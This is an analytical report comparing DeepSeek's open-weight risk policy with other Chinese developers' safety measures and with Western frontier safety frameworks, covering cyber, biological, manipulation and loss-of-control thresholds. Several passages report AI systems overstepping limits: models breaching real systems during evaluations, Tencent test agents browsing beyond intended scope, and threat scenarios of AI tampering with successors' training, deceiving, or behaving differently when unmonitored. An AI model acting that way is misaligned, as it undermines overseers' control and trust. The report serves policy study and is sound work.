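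The gap looked wider in the Lab's harder cyber test of early 2026, where the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, scored about half as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A new model that only just beat GLM-4.7 would have been L2 and still far from L3. Developers of both open and closed models have released stronger ones since, so the gap may have been different by December.

Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months for open-weight models. If that lag still holds and applies to cyber capabilities, DeepSeek's next flagship is more likely to be L2 than L3. Under the policy, DeepSeek's best models would then need extra analysis and a committee vote, but DeepSeek would rarely withhold them.

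The same lag suggests that an L3 restriction would work more like a delay than a permanent ban. If open-weight developers reach today's frontier within a year, a model that DeepSeek withholds now would become L1 or L2 in about that time, even if the company made no changes to it.

But the lag could shrink. Liu reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. When closed developers slow down, the frontier reference stops moving while DeepSeek keeps improving, so more of its models should reach L3. An American pause would therefore place tighter limits on DeepSeek, if it followed the rules.

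### What DeepSeek can decide freely, and what stays private

Much of the policy is discretionary. At L2, DeepSeek must "consider" a staged release, according to IThome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (IT之家), but it can decide against one. The committee invites outside experts when it thinks this necessary, and DeepSeek publishes a technical report where it thinks one appropriate. DeepSeek also chooses among the remedies for an unacceptable risk.

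DeepSeek must not release an L3 model unless the analysis finds a margin. The Chinese accounts by Cheng, Guancha and IThome all use 不得 ("must not") for this rule. Some foreign reports make it sound weaker, such as the Bulgarian report, which says release "may" be stopped. DeepSeek does, however, decide whether a margin exists.

DeepSeek also has some control over which models count as L3, through the choice of reference models and tests. If the frontier set included a closed model that only a few selected customers can use, this would raise the bar for L3, and fewer models would face the presumption against release. Limiting the set to models on general sale would have the opposite effect. DeepSeek could prevent suspicion by naming the reference models and tests before it evaluates a new model.

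DeepSeek does promise more openness than before. In an earlier South China Morning Post report, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, a person familiar with the matter described internal evaluations whose results DeepSeek had not announced. Under the policy, every general-purpose model comes with a model card. Cheng reports that the card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, and summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators. It must also explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model.

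Cheng's list of required contents does not include the model's level in each area or the record of its margin of safety. Guancha and Liu both ask whether the rules will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and such a conflict would be hardest to see here. If DeepSeek published an L3 model, a reader of the card could learn why the company considered it safe but might be unable to check how close the model had come to the red line. A model that DeepSeek withheld might have no card.

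## What have Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and other Chinese developers published or signed?

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have published general principles or safety measures for particular models. None of the three appears to have a document like DeepSeek's, which sets out in advance when a dangerous capability would stop a release. In October and November 2026, all three released models they had trained to be less useful for cyberattacks. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed a joint safety pledge by December 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish its own framework.

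### Principles and rules for users

Alibaba develops Qwen, one of the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models. Its main public statement on safety is *Model Governance*, a web page that lists six principles, including privacy protection and "trustworthiness and controllability". Alibaba bans uses of Qwen such as fraud, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children, and requires a qualified person to review the model's answers before anyone relies on them for high-risk medical, legal or financial decisions.

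On this page, Alibaba comes closest to addressing severe risk with a rule that bars customers from using its services to interfere with critical systems such as power grids and voting machines. A frontier risk framework would require Alibaba to find out whether a Qwen model could help somebody disable a power grid, and to decide beforehand what to do if it could. Alibaba instead places responsibility on "the people and organizations who deploy" the model.

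Alibaba enforces its rules through automated checks, human review and reports from users. It can suspend access to its hosted service, but it would have to rely on legal action against someone who misuses a downloaded copy of Qwen.

Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, has an AI safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Mint mentions no thresholds for severe risks in it. In November 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level at which they could do real harm, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent has apparently not said where that level lies for its own models.

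Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, had published even less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents, lists "None found" under safety and trust frameworks in its entry for one Moonshot product, *Kimi OK Computer*. Moonshot has since described safety measures for one model and stated an aim for its open releases.

In June 2026, METR's list of company policies did not include ByteDance, Baidu or MiniMax. Ding and Anderson do not name them among the developers that had reduced their models' hacking abilities by November. Any of the three may have internal rules, since DeepSeek was evaluating its models for frontier risks before it published a policy, but outsiders cannot check releases against unpublished rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis also found that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models, according to Kiến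 Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that safeguards on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in British and American government tests. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce the model's ability to carry out such operations.

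Moonshot found security material in two stages of its training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The first was mid-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Practising tasks that involve finding software flaws makes a model better at finding them, even if the developer only wanted to improve its general coding. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

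Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures, on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent and the other version 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. The comparison still shows the effect of the filtering more clearly than one with an older model would, because the two versions differed mainly in the filtering.

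The reduction is modest. If the scores are shares of tasks completed, the filtered model failed twice as often (19.0 per cent compared with 9.5) but still succeeded about four times in five. An attacker can also retry, and if failures were random, two attempts at each task would raise the success rate to about 96 per cent. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the model will fail some tasks on every attempt.

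K3.1 Pro also beat its predecessor on the test, so filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability between Moonshot's models but did not reverse it. One possible reason is that general coding skill and security skill overlap. Another is that a model can learn a good deal about security from ordinary internet text before mid-training begins.

Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest any of the three companies has come to announcing a threshold, and it resembles the top level of DeepSeek's policy. Read literally, it would allow Moonshot to release a model that is better at hacking than any existing open-weight model, as long as some closed model is better still. DeepSeek's policy has an intermediate level for such a model, which requires extra analysis and a committee vote. Moonshot's aim covers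 only cyber capability, and the company has not explained how it measures the frontier or who decides.

### Tencent's Hy4 and the line between attack and defence

Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November through its own services. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company had limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times article of the same title lists three kinds of material that Tencent filtered out: exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses).

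These categories don't neatly separate attack from defense. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and analysts use reverse engineering to understand malware, so removing this material made Tencent's model somewhat less useful to defenders. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that Tencent kept training data on generating "proofs of concept", which are short programs that trigger a flaw to show that it exists. Defenders need them to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but attackers can develop them into exploits.

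Tencent's internal specialists tested Hy4 and found no evidence that it adds to the risk of people hacking software or defeating security measures. They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Hy4 knows a lot of biology, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, but is less able to design open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models. That comparison is reassuring only if those models are themselves safe in this respect, or if the difficulty of designing experiments is what holds attackers back.

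Tencent published the weights on 20 November, sixteen days after the launch, under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. It also released a system card containing the cyber and biological results. Two of Tencent's own laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, did the security audit and found no obvious offensive risk. Although they are well placed to judge hacking skill, they would find it harder to delay one of their employer's main products.

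The reported measures do not address loss of control, although Tencent had a mild example of it in October. Agents it was using to test other companies' models browsed the web in unintended ways, and researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service, Amap. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible, found no evidence of deliberate targeting, and promised tighter controls on agents' internet access. Removing hacking lessons from the training data would not have prevented this, because an agent can visit a website without using an exploit.

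### Alibaba keeps its largest model closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. Like Tencent, it removed training data meant to strengthen attacks and kept data on detecting, verifying and repairing flaws, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026). It also gave the model further safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

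As a third measure, Alibaba included security checks alongside coding tests when training Qwen4-Max, so that the code it writes for ordinary customers would have fewer weaknesses such as broken access controls, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*. This makes the model's users safer but has little effect on whether a criminal could use it to attack someone else.

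Alibaba's experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at cyber-defence and significantly safer against offensive use. Kiến Thức adds that internal evaluations found no evidence that it could greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. La Opinión Online's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* points out that these were Alibaba's own tests and that nobody had verified them independently. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, the finding on dangerous tasks also depends on what Alibaba counts as a great increase.

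Still, Alibaba disclosed more about Qwen4-Max than about its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba launched that model in August without a technical report or model card, and lists downloadable weights for it. The closed release of Qwen4-Max is therefore a change of practice, but not necessarily a safety decision, since Ding and Anderson give no reason for it and a company that spends heavily on a model can earn more by keeping customers on its own servers. Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. Whether it filters their training data in the same way matters more for misuse, because anyone will be able to alter those models.

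### Did the draft export ban cause the change?

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and "world-leading" models could also face limits on use abroad. Ding and Anderson present the companies' reduced models as following this proposal.

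The draft is unlikely to explain the filtering, given the dates. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared and had to choose the training data well before that. Tencent launched Hy4 less than three weeks after the draft. The companies may have known what was coming, or they may have been reacting to earlier events, such as the summer's incidents in which American models attacked outside websites. The draft more plausibly explains Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights, because a company can make that decision on the day of a launch.

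Filtering might not satisfy the new rules. The Indian Express reports that the draft would also restrict AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities, and all three companies have promoted or preserved skills that help with this. The developers describe this ability as defensive, but the Ministry may regard it as sensitive.

In August 2026, Zhipu said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ding and Anderson add that Zhipu alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. However, two weeks is a short time to repair software that thousands of organisations may be running.

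Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive training material is a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. The modest reduction Moonshot measured is consistent with his view.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. Singer doubts that a lack of interest fully explains why they didn't sign.

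The Chinese AI Safety Commitments followed in December 2024, with seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as making such commitments for the first time, which implies that Zhipu signed both texts.

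He finds the wording similar, and in places identical, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. The table compares the two texts, based mainly on his account.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models for severe threats | Test models for severe threats |
| Thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | No comparable emphasis on red lines |
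| Halting | Plan what to do at a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | No comparable emphasis on steps after a threshold |
| Disclosure | Be open about capabilities, limits and risks; publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Be open about capabilities, limits and risks |
| Open-source models | No specific line | Adopt suitable safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed security requirements | More comprehensive security requirements |

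The two texts are most similar on testing and openness, and differ most on what a company must do with a bad result. The Seoul text requires signatories to say beforehand which results would be intolerable, whereas a signatory of the Chinese text could find a serious danger in testing, describe it honestly and release the model with whatever protection it thought appropriate. The Chinese text has the advantage of covering open-source releases, where Chinese developers are strongest, although it is hard to specify "suitable" measures for a model that nobody can recall.

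Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it welcomed AI. That explanation fits early 2025 better than late 2026, when DeepSeek adopted its own red lines and the government proposed to ban some exports. He also thought the similarities could make it easier for more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text and publish frameworks, though he did not predict that they would. In June 2026, METR's list still included no frameworks from Chinese companies.

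Zhipu's promise is the most specific, and it seems to have gone unfulfilled. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and METR still listed no policy from Zhipu 16 months later. The open-weight framework, which Zhipu staff helped write, appeared 21 months after the deadline and does not commit the company to anything. Several other signatories were also missing from METR's list.

The last table sorts the developers by what they have published about their own models. Singer writes that most makers of powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two pledges by January 2025, so some of the companies in the lower rows are probably also signatories.

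| Developer | Thresholds for severe risks | Pledges, principles and measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes, in its policy of December 2026 | Signed the Chinese commitments |
| Zhipu | None known for its own models | Signed at Seoul and apparently the Chinese text; delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | A stated aim for cyber capability only | Filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
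| Tencent | None known | General safety framework; filtered data and a system card for Hy4 |
| Alibaba | None known | Six principles and rules for users; filtered data and closed weights for Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance, Baidu, MiniMax | None known | No policy on METR's list in June 2026 |

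## How do the risk categories and thresholds compare with Western ones?

Chinese and Western developers worry about much the same dangers but measure them differently. All three Chinese documents cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI leave manipulation out of their frameworks but have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, a risk the Chinese documents do not treat separately. The biggest difference is that DeepSeek starts by comparing a model with rival models, whereas most Western thresholds are based on what a model can do or the help it gives an attacker.

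The Western documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version in under five months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework's cyber threshold to a new model, Astra, in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI also announced safeguards for models in training, such as keeping them off the internet and being able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These safeguards do not define a dangerous capability.

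The table also includes version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2, and the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Manipulation | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
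|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with separate red lines | Yes | No separate red line | Yes |
| Open-weight framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate red line | Red line only, no analysis of how openness affects it |
| DeepSeek policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate area | Yes |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Yes, two thresholds | No threshold | Yes | Yes, as sabotage by AI systems |
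| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No, handled elsewhere | Yes, as "self-improvement" | Research topics without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, plus radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, at an exploratory stage |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | Yes |
| EU Code | Yes | Yes, plus radiological and nuclear | Yes | Part of loss of control | Yes |

### Manipulation, AI research and loss of control

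OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns the risk instead to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into influence operations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He notes that the previous version had a "Critical" threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He accepts that society has to respond to some forms of persuasion, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

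Shanghai AI Lab's results lend some support to OpenAI's decision. The Lab placed most of the 18 models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a warning that applies to most models on the market does little to help a developer decide which one to hold back. But OpenAI's alternative depends on hosting the model, so open-weight developers have more reason than OpenAI to test for manipulation before release.

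Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation either, and none for cyberattacks. The lack of a cyberattack threshold is surprising because Anthropic found evidence in 2026 that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most severe risks and that it deals with others through its usage rules and research. Its regular risk reports must cover at least the four dangers for which it has thresholds and can cover more, so it may well test for cyber risk without a threshold for it.

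*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores frameworks partly on whether they explain why they leave out a risk. It gives one provider a zero on this point for omitting risks such as manipulation or loss of control without justification. OpenAI at least gives reasons for leaving out persuasion, as Tse and colleagues do for loss of control, and others can dispute those reasons.

The risk categories for automated AI research have similar names but differ in substance. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers triple both their computing power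 and the efficiency of their methods, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress would have doubled in speed if developers achieved two such years of gains, or 81-fold, in one year.

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 test of "uncontrolled AI research" compared how a model handled harmful requests when monitored and when unmonitored. An obedient model that did all of a laboratory's research would pass that test and still cross Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic worries about such a model even if people remain in control of it, because rapid progress could upset the balance of power between states and leave less time to deal with every other risk. Framework 2.0 lists no separate red line for this risk.

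Leaving this category out spares a developer from assessing a threshold that is very hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. However, a developer without the category has no agreed point at which to ask whether its models are speeding up their own development.

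The frameworks also differ in which loss-of-control scenarios they cover. Anthropic is mainly concerned, for now, with AI systems used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety. Shanghai AI Lab tests for deception and the ability to self-replicate. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint that triggers more testing, because it no longer thought that reaching the original threshold required stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists self-replication, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among its research topics.

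The ability to self-replicate adds less risk to a downloadable model than to a closed one, since anyone can already copy the weights. Whether the model would copy itself unprompted still matters, because people might not know where the copies were.

### Did DeepSeek take its list from the EU?

The EU Code requires developers to examine four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four areas are the same, except that they do not include radiological and nuclear weapons.

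This match alone is weak evidence of where the categories came from, because a competent team could have arrived at the same headings by reading almost any survey of the field. Google DeepMind covers the same four areas, and so does Framework 2.0, from which DeepSeek took its red lines. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as also crediting expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

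Similarities in the details are better evidence. The Code defines harmful manipulation as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". DeepSeek's definition has the same unusual pairing of large populations with individuals whose decisions have major consequences. Both documents also list similar stages for a weapon, from design and acquisition to distribution and use, and both distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do.

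DeepSeek's use of "systemic risk" in its title also suggests that Framework 2.0 was not its only source. The EU uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. In Framework 2.0, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI use it more narrowly, for harm that arises when many AI systems and people interact. Under that definition, DeepSeek would have had little reason to describe misuse by a single hacker as systemic.

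There is also a slight sign of influence from the open-weight framework. Exame quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions. Tse and colleagues made much the same point a month earlier, advising developers to focus mainly on which channel to use.

DeepSeek's drafters most likely took the red lines from Framework 2.0 and some of their definitions from the EU, either directly or through another text that had borrowed them. The surviving accounts are summaries and translations, which can make two phrases look more alike than they were in the originals. Only DeepSeek's drafts or its own list of references could settle this. Even proof of borrowing would not show that DeepSeek had accepted the Code's duties.

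One of those duties is to set thresholds. For each risk, a developer that signs the Code must normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests, weak safeguards and later improvements to the model.

DeepSeek's levels would meet part of this requirement, because they depend on capability and DeepSeek can measure them by running the same tests on several models. But L3 is the top level, so for a model already at L3, the next tier would have to be the red line, which DeepSeek draws mainly by expert judgement. DeepSeek would probably need to attach measurable indicators to its red lines for its policy to meet the Code's standard.

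The Code also lets a developer do less work on a model that is similar to a "safe reference model". Broadly, the reference must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know enough about how it works. DeepSeek's reference sets have no reported condition of this kind. A rival's model can be included in them because it is capable and available, even if nobody has established that it is safe.

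Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European Code, while Meta declined. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation to comply with the Code, even though its main framework does not track it.

### What a threshold measures

Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber, describe what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Testers can check much of this directly, and the threshold doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger model. The drawback is that it doesn't account for how the model is deployed, so a model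 meets the threshold whether its only user is a bank's security team or it is open to everyone.

For weapons, developers usually measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a particular kind of attacker. Reciting textbook facts therefore doesn't count against a model, since those facts add nothing to what the attacker could already do. But the result depends on what the developer assumes the attacker has without the model. OpenAI assumes the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon gives, as an example of a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

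Anthropic describes that attacker as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the specialist's place throughout the work, from designing the weapon to using it, and the result could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. This description gives testers a specific scenario to work from, although no ethical experiment could test the whole sequence.

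Framework 2.0 starts from an outcome and works back through a threat scenario. Meta also asks how much a model would contribute to such a scenario. This approach accounts for the setting, so the answer can differ between a bank and the public, but the developer must predict how a chain of events would unfold.

DeepSeek's levels measure a model's position relative to its rivals. This takes relatively little work, because the company only has to run the same tests on each model, not work out what a score of 60 means for a hospital or a power grid. As benchmarks become easier, DeepSeek can replace them without rewriting the levels. It can also use the comparison to identify releases that would give the public a new ability. But it can't tell from the comparison whether the abilities the public already has are tolerable, so it also needs the red lines.

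Most developers combine these methods. OpenAI's general definitions of its two levels, reproduced in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), describe effects outside the model. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones.

### One model under both sets of rules

A hypothetical model shows where these methods lead to different decisions. All the figures are invented.

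In a supervised study, 5 per cent of biology graduates complete a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory procedure with 2021 tools. The share is 20 per cent with the new model, 22 per cent with the best open-weight model already available, and 30 per cent with the best closed model.

In cyber tests, the new model finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits for 70 of 100 well-protected systems without guidance. The best open-weight model does this for 50 and the best closed model for 75.

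For biology, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a red line from the Chinese Framework 1.0: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". For cyber, the levels to compare are OpenAI's Critical and DeepSeek's L3, which covers models "at or above" the frontier in a risk area.

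| Document | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably High: safeguards before deployment | Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | Probably over the lower of its two thresholds: keep strong filters and access controls | No threshold to cross |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Yellow or red, depending on the setting | Yellow or red, depending on the setting |
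| Open-weight framework | Staged release or none | Staged release or none |
| DeepSeek policy | L1: routine evaluation, then publish | L2: red-line analysis and a committee vote |

The frameworks differ most on biology. OpenAI compares an attacker's 20 per cent chance of success using the new model with a 2021 baseline of 5 per cent, and concludes that the attacker's chances have quadrupled. DeepSeek compares the same 20 per cent with the 22 per cent chance using a model that anyone can already download, and concludes that the new model is slightly less useful to the attacker. OpenAI's comparison is better for deciding whether the world has become more dangerous since 2021, and DeepSeek's is better for deciding whether this release would add to the danger.

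The small gap would also be hard to detect statistically. By the usual standards for such experiments (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), researchers would need about 75 people in each group to distinguish 5 per cent from 20 per cent, but roughly 6,500 to distinguish 20 per cent from 22 per cent. Few developers could afford a study that large, so DeepSeek would have to use automated tests, which are cheaper but measure less well what a real person could achieve. Chance could decide which of two similar models ranks higher, and therefore whether the red lines are analysed at all.

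The Chinese biological red line is much stricter if read literally. It has no qualifier like "significantly", so even a model that lowered barriers only a little, as a good textbook does, would cross it. Assessors have to decide for themselves how much lowering is too much, and threat scenarios can help them. A fifteen-point improvement would matter a great deal if the model were open to everyone, and much less if only staff at a secure laboratory could use it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* adds that the framework pairs this red line with two standard question sets on biology, but question sets don't establish where the limit should be. Framework 2.0 may have refined the wording.

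OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the model's cyber risk more similarly than their labels suggest. DeepSeek rates the model only L2 because one closed model is slightly better, but L2 still requires a red-line analysis. A good analysis should find that the model can break into most well-protected systems unaided, and DeepSeek should then keep the weights private. The widest gap in this column is between two American companies, one with a detailed cyber threshold and one without any.

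### "Red", "Critical" and the size of the margin

The practical difference between a "red line" and OpenAI's "Critical" level is small, although "red line" sounds more like a ban. Both systems allow developers to release a dangerous model if they can control it. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. Under Framework 2.0, a developer must suspend work on a red-zone model but can resume once it has reduced the risk far enough.

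A more important difference is what a developer must do after crossing a threshold. At L3, DeepSeek will not publish the weights by default. At two of Anthropic's thresholds, the company plans largely to report and work towards goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring at the sabotage threshold, and pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap at the research threshold. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them on its own.

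However, these rules govern different actions. DeepSeek's default applies to an irreversible release, and DeepSeek may still offer the same model through its API. Anthropic can change the safeguards on its service every day, so it has less need to settle them all at launch.

Setting a margin of safety is a problem for both Chinese and Western frameworks. Neither DeepSeek nor Tse and colleagues say how large it should be. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that models could grow considerably between tests without crossing a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic later disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure in October 2024.

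At the same time, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It now has to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, using the best tests available at the time. Anthropic explained that preset tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

This experience is an argument against demanding a permanent number from the Chinese developers, but not against asking them to publish scores for each new model in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument-based approach also has a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

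### Open weights in the Western frameworks

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, and under its policy they are to be protected from theft. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to keep out very well-resourced attackers.

The same recommendations would still set a demanding standard for open release. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic wants a developer to show that its products or stolen weights will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Publishing the weights gives everyone the access a thief would have. A developer could no longer rely on security or filters, and would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge or that users could not restore it. Tse and colleagues require nearly the same for the green zone,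 although Anthropic reached this standard by considering theft.

Before openly releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case test. It retrained the model for biological and cyber misuse and concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold. Concordia AI and Zhipu recommend the same kind of test but would also lower the threshold, which OpenAI kept fixed. DeepSeek only switches off its service filters when testing.

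OpenAI uses the same threshold for open and closed models, which avoids counting the same weakness twice. But a few weeks of retraining by one company's staff will probably not reveal everything that others can do with the weights over several years, so a somewhat lower threshold for open models is reasonable.

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, mainly links its capability levels to security against theft. Meta's scenario method could account for open weights without a separate rule, because an attacker with the weights faces fewer obstacles than one with an account, so the model contributes more to the scenario. The result would depend on whether Meta's assessors included retraining in the scenario.

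### What happens when a rival is less careful

Anthropic's policy used to require safeguards that kept the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry should do together.

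This is the same marginal-risk reasoning that underlies DeepSeek's levels, but Anthropic must do more to use it. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must all approve the report. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from models others have released.

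OpenAI has a narrower exception. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, it may change its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The adjustment could weaken the safeguards required at each threshold but would not change the thresholds themselves.

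At DeepSeek, a competitor's release can automatically lower a model's level. This leaves less room for self-serving arguments, but nobody has to explain the change publicly. DeepSeek could adopt Anthropic's procedure for these cases only and require its ethics committee to approve each drop, with published reasons.

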